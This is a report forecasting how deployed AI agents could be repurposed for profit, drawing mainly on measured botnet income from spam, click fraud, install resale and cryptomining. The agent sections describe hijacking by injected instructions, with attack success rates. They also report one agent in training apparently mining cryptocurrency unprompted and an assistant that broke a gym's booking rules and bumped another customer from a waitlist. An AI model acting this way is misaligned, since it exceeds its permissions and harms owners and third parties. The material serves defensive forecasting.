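# Forecasting how deployed AI agents get repurposed for profit

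## Botnets, AI agents and how control turns into money

A botnet is a network of infected computers that one operator controls remotely without their owners' knowledge. The ways operators make money from botnets have changed over time, and have included sending spam, faking clicks on ads that advertisers then paid for (click fraud), mining cryptocurrency on victims' processors (illicit mining) and selling strangers the use of victims' home internet connections (residential proxies). The question of how control turns into money now also applies to AI agents, which are language models that work through tasks in steps, using tools, accounts and permissions that someone has given them. Some people have already repurposed agents, meaning that they turned them to profitable uses their owners or developers never intended. Forecasting repurposing means predicting which uses will come next and which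 will fail.

Botnets are a sensible place to start because there, too, control came before most of the ways to earn from it. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang et al., 2015), a survey of the criminal economy by researchers at Google and several American universities, traces the trade back to partnerships between malware authors and email spammers. Other criminals soon found many more ways to profit from an infected computer.

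### How a botnet works

*Business Model of a Botnet* (Putman, Abhishta and Nieuwenhuis, 2018) divides a botnet operation into six stages. The first is the motive, which is usually money, although some operators have acted for amusement, status or a cause. The operator then recruits computers by infecting them with malicious software or paying someone else to do it. In the third stage, the infected machines, or bots, take orders from a command-and-control centre, which is one or more computers running the software that steers the network. The operator then looks for customers, often on underground forums and marketplaces. The last two stages are the attack and any proceeds from it.

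Many botnet operators rent out the network or its services and never carry out a scheme of their own. Putman and colleagues describe renting as more common than selling the underlying code. A "booter", for example, is a service that floods a website with traffic until it goes down. The customer pays a fee and doesn't have to operate any bots.

The person who infects a machine may also not be the one who earns from it. In the pay-per-install trade, one group infects computers and sells access to them by the thousand, and each buyer installs software for their own scheme. Thomas and colleagues cite a finding by Caballero and colleagues that this trade distributed at least 60% of the most prevalent malware families in 2011. A forecaster can therefore infer little about what a computer's controller will do with it from how it was infected. The use can also change without any new infection, as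 soon as a new buyer sends different software to the same machines.

### One handbag sale from end to end

Control of a computer earns no money until somebody pays for something on it. Thomas and colleagues use the example of a spammer advertising replica designer handbags on Twitter to show how many people can be involved between gaining control and getting paid.

The spammer buys fake Twitter accounts in large numbers from a merchant who registers them in bulk. Some of the merchant's own suppliers sell access to proxies, computers that relay his traffic so that the registrations do not all seem to come from one place. Some employ people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. Others receive the text messages that Twitter sends to check a new user's phone number. The spammer uses the accounts to post links to a shop that sells replica handbags, and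 a few links reach the timeline of a real person, who clicks. One supplier makes the shop's web address work and another hosts the shop. The shop belongs to an affiliate program, a business that runs the storefront, charges the customer's card, arranges for an illegal manufacturer to deliver the bag, and pays a commission to whoever brought the customer in, in this case the spammer.

Infected computers are barely visible in this example, but they can do much of the work by relaying the account merchant's traffic or hosting the shop. A botnet operator who supplies the relays sells the use of each machine's network address to the account merchant, who has no interest in handbags. The merchant pays through whatever service they both trust. In the experience of Thomas and colleagues, in 2015 this was more often WebMoney or PayPal than cryptocurrency.

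A monetization path is a complete route from control of a machine to money. It consists of an asset (something the machine has that someone will pay for), a buyer, and a way to collect. The cash-out is the step that turns the proceeds into money the operator can spend, and it is often the bottleneck. Thomas and colleagues cite work by Levchenko and colleagues in which only three banks accepted the payments for 95% of the web addresses in spam. Stolen credit cards pose a different difficulty, because the cardholder can dispute the charge. Thieves therefore try to turn the cards into something a bank cannot take back, such as virtual goods from a game or cryptocurrency mined with cloud computing time bought on the card.

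### Who pays in the end

Thomas and colleagues sort this activity into profit centers and support centers. A profit center moves money from victims into the criminal economy. Examples include spam-advertised goods, fake antivirus software, click fraud, investment scams and the emptying of stolen bank accounts. These range from sales to unwitting customers to outright theft, and the closer a scheme is to theft, the more likely its victims are to dispute the payment or report it. A support center sells other criminals goods or services such as infected computers, CAPTCHA solving and other human labour, hosting, proxies, and fake accounts and followers. In the handbag example, the sale of the bag is the only profit center, and the customer's payment funds everyone else in the chain.

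The taxonomy rests on the claim that support centers cost money to run, so they cannot survive without an eventual payment from outside the criminal market. Thomas and Bursztein (2015), in *New research*, a plainer summary on Google's security blog, state as a rule that every scheme has a profit center somewhere. A forecaster can use this as a quick test by asking, when a proposed use of a hijacked machine earns money only from other criminals, who pays those criminals.

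The rule is a little too strict, though, because the survey itself includes exceptions. Performers can buy fake views to look popular, and businesses can hire attackers to knock a competitor's website offline. In 2012 somebody used more than 25,000 fake accounts to drown out discussion of alleged fraud in Russia's parliamentary elections. In such cases the outside money comes from a willing customer, and the person harmed pays the criminals nothing. It is therefore safer to look for a buyer than for a victim who can be made to pay.

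Thomas and colleagues found almost every part of the chain on sale, but that does not prove there were buyers, and they left open how widely criminals bought these parts instead of making their own. *Plug and Prey?*, a later study of anonymous online markets, addresses that gap by examining which parts suppliers have actually turned into commodities.

The 2015 survey also makes a distinction that carries over well to AI agents. An infected computer has "commodity technical resources", which are its network address, bandwidth, processor and storage. These are much the same from one machine to another, except that location matters. Pay-per-install buyers paid at least ten times as much for computers in the United States or Britain as for those in other countries outside Europe. The computer also has "unique data resources", which depend on who owns it, such as passwords, card numbers, membership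 of a social network or a website's rank in search results. Anyone who needs computation can use a processor for as long as the infection lasts, whereas a stolen account is useful only until its owner takes it back, and somebody first has to work out what it is good for.

### What a deployed agent holds

A deployed agent is one that people have put to real work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent as a loop in which the system observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, looks at the result, and repeats until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the agency responsible for Australia's cyber security, emphasizes the model's access to tools, data, memory and workflows, within goals and permissions that humans set. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls everything an agent can reach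 through this access its action space.

Someone who wants to profit from an agent can treat its action space as a list of assets. The first is the model budget, since each step of the agent's loop uses computation that somebody pays for. Using or reselling another person's paid access to a language model without permission is called LLMjacking. Like an infected computer's processor, the budget is something almost anyone could use, whereas the agent's accounts and the data behind them, such as a mailbox or a customer database, are unique to the owner.

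Standing permissions don't fit neatly into either category. An agent may be allowed to change records, run commands or send messages without asking each time, and part of the value is that other people and systems will treat those actions as the owner's. A few agents can also make payments, which makes the path to profit considerably shorter because the asset is already money.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. All five browser agents could click, type and navigate on web pages, and eight of the 13 business-workflow agents could work through customer databases and update records. Agents on six of the products could start work when an email arrived or a database changed, and run with no person involved. Four browser agents asked for approval, but only at risky steps such as logging in or paying. Twelve of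 the 30 products either gave users no way to monitor usage or warned them only when they hit a limit, which would help anyone secretly spending another person's model budget. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so a feature missing from the index may just be undocumented. Agents probably have more access a year later.

An agent can also gain uses after deployment, which is scope expansion. Sometimes the owner adds a tool; 20 of the 30 products supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside tools and data. Sometimes a buyer appears for something the agent already had. Infected computers changed in this second way when cryptocurrency made it possible to earn money directly from running their existing processors.

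### How an agent differs from an infected PC

An infected PC runs whatever program its controller sends, but an outsider can sometimes steer an AI agent without infecting anything. Agents act on text, and current designs generally put the developer's instructions into the same input as the emails, files and web pages the agent reads, so an outsider who gets his own instructions into that material may be able to steer the agent. The *Technical Blog* of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this agent hijacking.

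An outsider's control of an agent is patchy, however. CAISI tried five malicious tasks on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. On average, single attempts succeeded 57% of the time, and the success rate rose to 80% when CAISI repeated each attempt 25 times, with large differences between tasks. These figures are too old to be a good guide to current models, but they illustrate a pattern that forecasters would not expect from the history of botnets. An outsider may control an agent for one kind of task but not another, and an attempt that fails once may succeed when repeated.

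Agents may also be more versatile than botnets. A botnet operator who wanted a new use for his machines had to write or buy new software, while an agent may need only a new description of the job. It can also take on work that criminals used to hire people for, such as the blog and forum posts that freelancers wrote for spammers in the 2015 survey. This makes new ideas easier to try, which is a reason to expect new uses to appear faster than they did with botnets. However, almost all the agents in the index relied on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so a handful of companies can look for abuse and cut off access. No company ever had that kind of control over the world's infected PCs.

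### Outsider, owner or the agent itself

Repurposing by an outsider is the closest match to a botnet, because the owner pays and someone else collects the profit. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that attackers used other people's AI models to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

An agent's owner or user can also repurpose it for profit. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet*, describes a case involving Google's command-line coding agent. The permissions are genuine and the person giving orders is entitled to give them, so defences against intruders have no break-in to detect. The model's developer and the eventual victims are better placed to notice the misuse.

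Finally, the agent may start an activity that nobody asked for. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba caught ROME, an agent still in training, trying to mine cryptocurrency. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a case from everyday use, in which an assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list.

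Neither case shows a complete way to make money. The gym booking involved no profit, and mining pays only if a person or an agent can collect and spend the coins. Axios notes that cryptocurrency gives agents a way to exchange funds, so collection is possible. Prices and buyers help predict what a criminal will do, but they are a poor guide to what an agent will do unprompted. Forecasting that requires other evidence, mostly from training logs and incident reports.

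### The forecaster's question

For any deployed agent, the forecaster asks what it holds, who would pay for that, whether the seller could collect the money, and how soon someone is likely to try. A larger uncertainty is whether agents will open new sources of profit. In 2015 Thomas and colleagues expected phones and cloud computers to become new infrastructure for existing schemes, with cryptocurrency as the one interesting new source of profit. Agents may likewise only supply cheaper accounts, text and labour to old frauds, or their authority to act and pay on someone's behalf may open a source of money that infected PCs never offered. The difference matters a lot because defenders already know something about interrupting the old frauds.

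Organisations that are granting permissions to AI agents are the first to need forecasts of how those agents could be repurposed for profit. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries issued jointly, warns that people can misuse or misappropriate agents and tells organisations to anticipate what could go wrong. Developers also need these forecasts to decide which actions should wait for a person's approval.

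A company can make a criminal scheme more expensive when the scheme depends on its services. Thomas and Bursztein report that Google raised the black-market price of its own accounts by 30–40% by studying how merchants registered them in bulk. Those researchers could observe an existing market, but a forecaster of agent repurposing has to find the weak link before there is much of a market to observe.

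## What botnets earned from spam and click fraud

Botnet operators do not publish accounts, so nearly every figure for what they earned is an outside estimate. Researchers have counted orders at a copy of a spammer's shop, bought goods to see which bank took the money, searched an advertising network's logs for fake clicks, and collected the prices that criminals quote each other. These methods measure different things, so a forecaster who compares the headline numbers directly may rank the businesses in the wrong order. A shop's sales overstate the spammer's income because the shop keeps a share, and an advertiser's losses overstate a click fraudster's income because middlemen take a cut.

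### Inside the Storm botnet

Spammers began using infected home computers because mail servers had started checking shared blacklists of network addresses that sent spam, and these computers had addresses that were not yet listed. The Sobig worm was already installing spam relays in 2003. An infected machine was valuable for its network address and its ability to send mail, and the money came from people who bought the advertised products.

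In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured how often people bought what spam advertised. They worked inside Storm, a botnet that spread through its own spam. An IBM employee had claimed that Storm's spam earned "millions and millions of dollars every day", and there was no public data to check his claim.

In Storm, a few master servers issued instructions, some of the infected computers relayed them as proxies, and the rest were workers that sent the spam. Kanich and colleagues let Storm infect eight machines in their laboratory, which then served as proxies, and altered some of the instructions in transit so that links in the spam led to the researchers' own websites. One site closely copied the online pharmacy that Storm advertised. Visitors could fill a shopping basket, but clicking "Checkout" produced an error page, so nobody paid or typed in a card number. The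 other site imitated a fake postcard page that Storm used to infect more computers, with a harmless program in place of the malware. The workers would have sent the same messages anyway, so the experiment added no spam.

The pharmacy measurements ran for 26 days in March and April 2008, and the postcard measurements for a week in March.

| Stage | Pharmacy spam | Postcard spam |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on the workers' lists | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 |
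| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 |
| Visits by real people to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Attempts to buy, or runs of the program | 28 | 316 |

About one pharmacy spam message in 12.4 million led to an attempted purchase. The 28 attempted purchases totaled $2,731.88, and all but one included male-enhancement products.

Kanich and colleagues estimated that their proxies had handled about 1.5% of Storm's workers, which implies sales of about $7,000 a day for the whole botnet, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. They calculated annual sales of $3.5 million by assuming that Storm sent pharmacy spam continuously at the active-day rate. With the pauses they observed, annual sales would be about $2.6 million.

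The annual figure is based on only 28 orders, so chance alone could put it anywhere from about $2.3 million to $5 million. The 1.5% share is also an estimate, and a click on "Checkout" doesn't prove that the card would have worked. Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against applying their conversion rates to other campaigns. Still, the measurement is enough to settle the original argument, at least for pills, because even if the daily figure were a hundred times too low, pharmacy sales would come to less than a million dollars a day.

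The shop also probably belonged to an affiliate program, which would have kept about half of the revenue. Sending spam cost a little under $80 per million messages, so a customer who hired someone to send 350 million would have paid more than $25,000 to earn a commission of perhaps $1,400. Renting would have made sense only at a twentieth of the price. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's operators were selling the pills themselves. They found some evidence for this, since the pharmacy campaign and the campaign that spread Storm had almost identical mixes of target addresses, and both used addresses harvested from Storm's own victims. A use that loses money for someone renting a botnet can be profitable for the person who already controls it, so a forecaster who rules out a use based on market prices may be wrong.

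Recipients of the postcard emails ran the program at nearly 50 times the rate at which recipients of the pharmacy emails tried to buy pills. Kanich and colleagues estimated that such campaigns could recruit 3,500 to 8,500 new machines a day. Storm needed replacements because a machine's address quickly loses its value for sending spam. Of the workers that reported on deliveries, 81% appeared on one widely used blacklist. Workers added to the list during the study were typically added about an hour and a half after they received instructions to send spam.

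### Following the payment

Kanich and colleagues tracked purchases only as far as the checkout. Three years later, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues completed purchases for *Click Trajectories* to find out who handled the money.

The researchers began with nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, gathered from spam traps, security companies and captive bots. They visited web pages covering 98% of the links and sorted the shops that sold drugs, replica luxury goods and software into 45 affiliate programs. Then they tried to buy something from each major program. Of 120 attempts, banks authorized 76 and settled 56. The researchers paid with prepaid cards whose issuer gave them the transaction records, so they could see which bank collected each payment.

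The business was spread across many countries, and a single purchase could involve six of them. On 27 October the Grum botnet sent an email advertising Viagra. The email linked to a web address registered in Russia nine days earlier, with a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The shop's payment page was on a machine in Turkey, and a bank in Azerbaijan took the money. Ten days after the order, a packet arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

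Only 13 banks handled the 76 authorized purchases. Levchenko and colleagues then weighted the programs by how much spam advertised them, and concluded that three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods in their spam collection. Thomas and colleagues later cited this figure, which is easy to misread because it measures shares of spam rather than money. A program that sent huge amounts of spam for few sales therefore counts heavily. Levchenko and colleagues also assumed that every shop in a program used the bank seen in the test purchases, though they found only two exceptions. The study gives no total for income.

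Merchant accounts were the part of the spam business that was hard to replace. Spammers could buy a web address for under a dollar and move to new servers on demand, but Levchenko and colleagues could find nobody who would provide a merchant account in less than five days. Over the next four months, many programs kept using the same banks, though others moved.

A later study, Kanich's *Characterizing Internet Scams through Underground Infrastructure Infiltration* (2012), came closer to measuring the shops' revenue. It used the fact that a shop's order numbers usually go up by one with each order. If a researcher places two orders some time apart and the second number is 24 higher than the first, 23 other orders came in between. Kanich used this to infer order rates for ten affiliate programs, then multiplied them by estimates of the average order value to get monthly revenue. He also tested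 whether the numbers might be rising with time rather than with orders. The method captures a whole program's orders, so it avoids having to scale up from 1.5% as the Storm estimate did, but it counts orders and not successful payments. It also combines the work of every spammer who advertised for the program, so it is little help in estimating what any single botnet earned.

An operator's costs can be seen only from inside the operation. Researchers gained access to many of the control servers of another botnet, Cutwail, and *The Underground Economy of Spam* uses what they found there to approximate the cost of running a spam campaign.

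### Selling infected machines by the thousand

An operator who doesn't want to run spam or click fraud can turn to the pay-per-install trade. Pay-per-install services typically pay affiliates a commission to infect computers, and a small program on each computer then downloads the clients' software. Caballero, Grier and colleagues studied this trade from the buyers' end in *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011). One service they followed had operated under a series of brand names since about 2005.

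Caballero and colleagues wrote programs that imitated those requests without installing anything or earning any affiliate a commission. Between August 2010 and February 2011 they ran the programs against four services, appearing to be in 15 countries for most of the services, and collected over a million downloads of 9,153 distinct files. They compared the August downloads with a security company's list of the 20 most common malware families. Twelve of the families were among the downloads, three were unclear and five were missing. The "at least 60%" in the 2015 survey comes from this comparison. It is a share of families, not of infected machines, and it probably undercounts the trade, since other services existed.

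Sellers' own websites listed a thousand installations at $100 to $180 in the most sought-after countries, usually the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the cheapest, mostly in Asia. These are asking prices, and nobody knows how many sales the services made at them.

The countries where buyers wanted infected machines depended on who would pay them. Rustock, a spam botnet, bought machines everywhere, since a machine in any country can send spam. Sellers of fake antivirus software, who charged frightened users to remove nonexistent infections, concentrated on Europe and the United States, where they could find victims who read the language and had a suitable way to pay. One click fraud program, Gleishug, appeared only on American machines.

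Sellers could earn more from a machine than the price of one installation, because they could sell the same machine repeatedly. When Caballero and colleagues ran one service's program in a controlled environment, it brought in at least ten other programs within ten minutes, some of them from rival install services. Each sale earned the seller more money but also made the owner more likely to notice and clean the computer. Some affiliates apparently bought installations from one service and resold them to another at a higher price, and a few bought from the same service they were selling to.

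By 2016 the commercial pay-per-install trade was larger than the criminal one. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* covers four large networks that bundled unwanted programs with other downloads. Developers paid $0.10 to $1.50 per installation, and the researchers estimated that such networks drove over 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times the number for malware. The developers made their money back from users, for example by inserting advertisements into web pages or charging exorbitant subscription fees.

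### ZeroAccess and the advertisers

Click fraud takes money from advertisers, and the infected machine's owner may never notice. Botnets were doing this by 2006, when the Clickbot.A botnet was clicking on search advertisements.

Click fraudsters earn money through the revenue that search engines share with other websites. When an advertisement appears on another company's website, the search engine typically keeps about 30% of what the advertiser pays and passes on the rest. That company may pass the advertisement on to a chain of smaller sites, each taking a share. A fraudster needs only an obscure site at the end of the chain and a supply of clicks. *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (Pearce, Dave and colleagues, 2014) points out that the chain also launders the money, because it reaches the fraudster as ordinary advertising revenue. The advertising industry collected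 and paid out the money, so click fraudsters, unlike spammers, did not have to find a bank willing to take card payments.

The first versions of the ZeroAccess botnet date from 2009, and in 2010 it mainly distributed fake antivirus software to about 250,000 computers. In May 2011 its operators switched to click fraud and cryptocurrency mining, shortly before a major crackdown closed most fake antivirus programs. By August 2013 it included an estimated 1.9 million computers. The network only delivered modules, and an infected computer did nothing harmful without one, so the operators needed only a new module to change business.

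During 2013 the botnet ran two kinds of click fraud. One module opened web pages in a hidden window and clicked on the advertisements. The other sent users to an advertiser's site when they clicked on an ordinary search result. The hijacked searches were much harder to detect because a real person arrived at a relevant site and occasionally bought something.

On 5 December 2013 Microsoft and Europol seized the servers that directed both modules. Pearce and colleagues had click records from a large advertising network for the days before and after, and they expected sites that relied on ZeroAccess to lose most of their clicks when the servers were seized. But honest traffic can stop just as abruptly, for instance when an advertiser's budget runs out, and their statistical test flagged many "significant" changes even between two ordinary days. So they looked for several signs together: a collapse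 in clicks at the seizure, a revival at some sites when the operators sent out a replacement module within hours, and a large overlap between the addresses behind the clicks and a list of infected machines. This identified 54 "ad units" (roughly, separate sellers of traffic) that relied mainly on ZeroAccess.

From those 54, Pearce and colleagues estimated that the whole botnet made about a million fake clicks a day, which plausibly cost advertisers on the order of $100,000 a day, or about ten cents a click. They had to scale up their data a lot, since the advertising network probably saw only about a tenth of the fraud and the list of infected machines covered only about 60% of the botnet. They call the estimate coarse-grained, and it is better read as tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars a day than as a measurement of $100,000.

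Other estimates for the same botnet vary widely. Pearce and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of $2.7 million a month, or roughly $90,000 a day, while SecurityWeek reported the security company Kindsight's figure of $900,000 a day. The lower figures deserve more weight because Pearce and colleagues based theirs on click records and a known interruption.

None of these numbers is the operators' income. If the search engine kept its usual 30%, at most about $70,000 of each $100,000 went to everyone further down the chain, and the operators received only part of that. They also used click fraud money to pay other people to infect more computers, according to SecurityWeek, which drew on research by the security company Sophos.

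The day after the seizure, the operators sent out modules that stopped the fraud and contained the words "WHITE FLAG". They restarted the fraud in March 2014 without the search hijacking, and the botnet was still clicking on advertisements that August.

### The makers of Mirai change business

In 2016, three Americans built Mirai, a botnet of routers, cameras and other household devices, for denial-of-service attacks. The US Department of Justice announced their guilty pleas in December 2017. According to the department, between December 2016 and February 2017 they also infected more than 100,000 devices, mostly home routers in the United States, and used them mainly for advertising fraud.

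According to court papers, the proceeds were over $180,000 in bitcoin at January 2017 prices. Unlike the ZeroAccess figure, this is money that the operators received, as they admitted under oath. It is probably a minimum, because pleas tend to cover what prosecutors can trace. That is about $1.80 per device over two or three months, at least ten times the price of a new American installation in Caballero and colleagues' data. The comparison is rough because the two figures are six years apart and concern different kinds of device, but it suggests why someone with a working botnet would keep it and run the fraud himself.

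The devices had little computing power and held few passwords worth stealing, but they were useful for click fraud because advertising networks saw clicks coming from American homes. People who had built a botnet for another purpose found that the same kind of device also worked for this, and advertisers ended up paying although the attacks had never targeted them.

### Hijacked servers and television boxes

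In January 2024 Cado Security, a cloud security company, reported that attackers had taken over poorly secured servers and used them to earn credits on 9Hits, a web traffic exchange. Members of the exchange run software that visits other members' websites, which earns them credits to spend on visits to their own. The attackers ran this software on the hijacked servers and linked it to their own account, so they received the credits. They also ran a cryptocurrency miner on the same machines.

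Cado called this the first documented case of malware using the 9Hits program. The server's owner paid for the processing and bandwidth, and the reward was visits from other members. It is unknown whether any of this became money, because credits are valuable only to someone who wants traffic or can sell it. The case makes this a sighted path, meaning one with at least one real example. Spam and click fraud have long been established paths, meaning that several independent groups earn money from them.

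Advertising fraud has since spread to infected home devices such as television boxes. In March 2025 HUMAN Security, a company that detects such fraud, reported on BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of more than a million cheap Android devices. Some came with the malware already installed. The devices loaded hidden advertisements, clicked on others, and relayed strangers' internet traffic. HUMAN found that several groups shared the devices and ran different schemes on them. When Google sued the operators that July, it said more than ten million devices were infected.

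Fraudsters can also get the same asset without a conventional botnet. In September 2025 HUMAN described SlopAds, a group of 224 Android apps with 38 million downloads. At its peak the apps generated 2.3 billion requests for advertisements a day. Each request only offers advertising space, and an advertiser pays nothing unless it buys that space. The request count, like the device counts for BADBOX 2.0, therefore shows the scale of the operation but not its earnings. The Mirai pleas remain better evidence of what operators earn from advertising fraud, and the ZeroAccess study remains better evidence of what it costs advertisers.

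The table gives the earliest case mentioned above for each path, which may not be the first that ever occurred.

| Path | First sighting | Asset | Payer | Measured income | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy spam | Spam relays by 2003; Storm's sales in 2008 | Network address that can send mail | People buying pills | About $7,000 a day in sales, before the shop's share | Kanich and colleagues scaled up 28 attempted orders |
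| Sale of installations | About 2005 | Ability to run a buyer's software | Other criminals | No total; $7 to $180 per thousand machines | Caballero and colleagues collected sellers' advertised prices |
| Click fraud by ZeroAccess | Botnet click fraud by 2006; ZeroAccess from 2011 | Home connections and users' searches | Advertisers | Operators' income unknown; advertisers lost about $100,000 a day | Pearce and colleagues compared click logs before and after a seizure |
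| Click fraud by the makers of Mirai | December 2016 | Home routers' connections | Advertisers | Over $180,000 | US guilty pleas |
| Traffic-exchange credits | January 2024 | Servers' processing and bandwidth | Other members, in visits | None | Cado Security analysed an attack |
| Hidden advertisements and clicks on BADBOX 2.0 devices | March 2025 | Home devices and their connections | Advertisers | None | HUMAN Security and Google counted devices |

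## What botnets earned from mining and from reselling connections

Spam and click fraud both depend on an infected machine's network address. In the slides for a study of mining, Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues compare the address with the machine's computing power, which botnet operators had mostly left idle until they could mine with it. Mining doesn't interfere with spam or click fraud, so operators could add it to whatever their botnets already did. The resale of home internet connections later gave operators another way to make money from the address.

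Researchers know much more about botnets' income from mining than from proxies. Many cryptocurrency payments are public, so researchers could add up what some botnets received. Proxy sellers keep their accounts private, and the best figure for their income comes from a criminal indictment.

### How a computer earns cryptocurrency

A network of computers, rather than a central bank, keeps Bitcoin's public list of payments, called the blockchain, and adds a new block of payments about every ten minutes. To add a block, a computer must find a number that, when combined with the new payments and put through a fixed formula, gives a result below a target. Nobody knows a shortcut, so the computer guesses, often millions of times a second. The first to find a suitable number receives newly created bitcoins. The network adjusts the target so that blocks keep arriving at the same rate however many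 computers take part, so a miner's expected income is a share of a fixed payout. In UC San Diego's *Using stolen computer processing cycles to mine Bitcoin*, one of the researchers behind the mining study compares mining to a lottery. A single PC will almost never win, so miners join pools, which combine their guesses and divide the winnings.

A botnet operator mines cryptocurrency without buying equipment or electricity, which honest miners have to pay for. The operator also needs no customer for the work, because the cryptocurrency network pays miners in new coins, which can then be sold on currency exchanges.

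### Following the bitcoins

*Botcoin* (2014) was the first large-scale study of botnets that mined. Huang's 2017 dissertation, *Using Crypto-currencies to Measure Financial Activities*, reprints the study and dates the first Bitcoin-mining malware to June 2011. Several botnets that already had other businesses, including ZeroAccess, soon took up mining.

The blockchain shows every payment but lists wallet addresses (roughly, account numbers), not names, so the researchers had to work out which addresses belonged to botnets. They collected more than 2,000 malicious programs that connected to mining pools, then extracted the account name or wallet address each program used to claim its share. Where they found only an account name, they asked the pool's operator, and some operators gave them the payout address or the total paid.

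They then looked up the addresses on the blockchain and counted only payments from mining pools, which left out money the operators received for other things. When a single payment came from several addresses, they linked those addresses to the same owner, since the payer must normally hold the secret key to each. They converted each payout to dollars at that day's exchange rate.

Ten mining operations received at least $118,000, or about 4,500 bitcoins, between late 2011 and November 2013. BMControl, the largest in dollars, received 3,097 bitcoins worth $46,301. Fareit, a botnet whose operators had previously stolen passwords and flooded websites with traffic, started mining only in April 2013. It received less than a tenth as many bitcoins as BMControl, but they were worth $30,448 because the price had risen. The total appears to leave out DLoad.asia, one of the earliest operations. A pool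 operator estimated that the operation had earned at least 10,000 bitcoins, which would have added only about $10,000 at the price of roughly a dollar each.

These sums are small compared with the income from spam or click fraud. ZeroAccess is the most direct comparison because its operators did both mining and click fraud. Huang traced a total of $8,291 in mining income to it, while Pearce and colleagues estimated that its click fraud cost advertisers about $100,000 a day. The mining figure covers only the wallets the researchers found, and the operators received only part of what advertisers lost, but neither point is likely to explain such a large gap.

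Mining also cost victims more in electricity than it earned the operators. ZeroAccess's traced mining averaged about three billion guesses a second, equivalent to 750 ordinary PCs making about four million each. If each PC used 30 watts for a year, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the owners together paid $19,710 for electricity, more than twice what the operators received. For BMControl, the same method gives about $65,000 in electricity against $46,301 in income. These estimates are rough because the researchers assumed one typical processor and a full year of mining.

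Most operators sold their coins quickly. ZeroAccess's operators sent more than 90% of their traced mining income directly to an exchange, with a median delay of about a week. If all the operators had kept their 4,500 bitcoins until the end of November 2013, when the price was about $1,100, they would have been worth around $5 million. A forecaster who values old mining income at a later price will greatly overstate what the criminals earned at the time.

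### Why ordinary PCs stopped earning bitcoins

Huang gives a simple formula for what one infected machine earns in a day:

daily income in dollars = 86,400 × R × D × U

The first number is the seconds in a day. R is the machine's speed in millions of guesses a second, D is the number of bitcoins a miner can expect per million guesses, and U is the price of a bitcoin in dollars. On 30 November 2013, D was about eight trillionths of a bitcoin and U was about $1,100. A cheap PC making four million guesses a second earned about 0.3 cents a day, and 10,000 of them earned about $31. For most of 2012 and early 2013, the same PC had earned more than a cent a day, even though bitcoins were worth far less then.

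This happened because D collapsed. Manufacturers had begun selling chips that could do only Bitcoin's calculation. A mining machine built from them could make 13 trillion guesses a second, over a million times as many as a desktop PC. The network pays out a fixed number of coins, so each new machine reduced everyone else's share, and D fell faster than U rose. According to UC San Diego, a botnet of 10,000 PCs could make about $100 a day at the height of the Bitcoin rush and less than $10 a day by February 2014.

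Whether this ended the business depended on what else the operator did with the machines. Huang put the price of a cheap infected PC at 0.2 to 1 cent. Mining revenue of a cent a day covered that within a day, so mining alone could justify building a botnet in 2012. At 0.3 cents a day or less, it might take several days, and nobody had good data on how long infections lasted. But an operator who had already paid for the machines with spam or click fraud had to cover only the small cost of running a miner, so Huang and the other researchers expected Bitcoin mining to remain worthwhile for large botnets.

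That expectation proved wrong for Bitcoin. In *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) checked the Bitcoin addresses in their malware collection against the available pools and found less than $5,000 in earnings. The reasoning was sound, though, because operators still had idle processors that cost them almost nothing to use and only needed a different coin to mine.

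### Monero and the revival of mining

Botnet operators had started switching to other coins before Bitcoin mining stopped being profitable. In July 2012, researchers found the first malware that mined Litecoin, a variant of Bitcoin with a different formula. BMControl's operators later switched to Litecoin and received 453 litecoins, worth about $900, between April and August 2013. These early switches are relevant to whether an observer in 2013 could have foreseen the revival of botnet mining.

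Monero, which launched in 2014, suited botnets better. Its formula required memory as well as processing speed, which took away most of the advantage of specialised chips. Its developers also changed the formula from time to time, so chips built for the old version could no longer mine it. Monero also conceals who pays whom, which makes it harder to trace criminals through their coins.

Because of that secrecy, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil could not repeat the Bitcoin method, so they relied on pools that publish how much they have paid each wallet. They started with about 4.5 million malware samples dating from 2007 to early 2019, identified 1.2 million as miners or supporting programs, and extracted the wallets. They then grouped the samples into campaigns based on shared features such as a wallet or a server.

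Researchers found payments to 2,235 malware campaigns that mined Monero. These campaigns had received about 741,000 monero, at least 4.37% of all the monero in circulation, worth about $58 million at the time of payment. The true total was probably higher, because one mining pool, minergate, published nothing about payments, and the researchers found almost 5,000 email addresses that malware used to mine there.

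The coin count is more reliable than the dollar figure. One campaign that started in September 2014 received 32,886 monero, worth $53,000 when the mining pools paid it out. Another that started two years later received 23,300 monero, worth about $2 million. Nobody knows when either group sold its coins. At the 2019 prices of $50 to $110 that the security company ESET (2019) reported, the full 741,000 monero would have been worth $37 million to $82 million.

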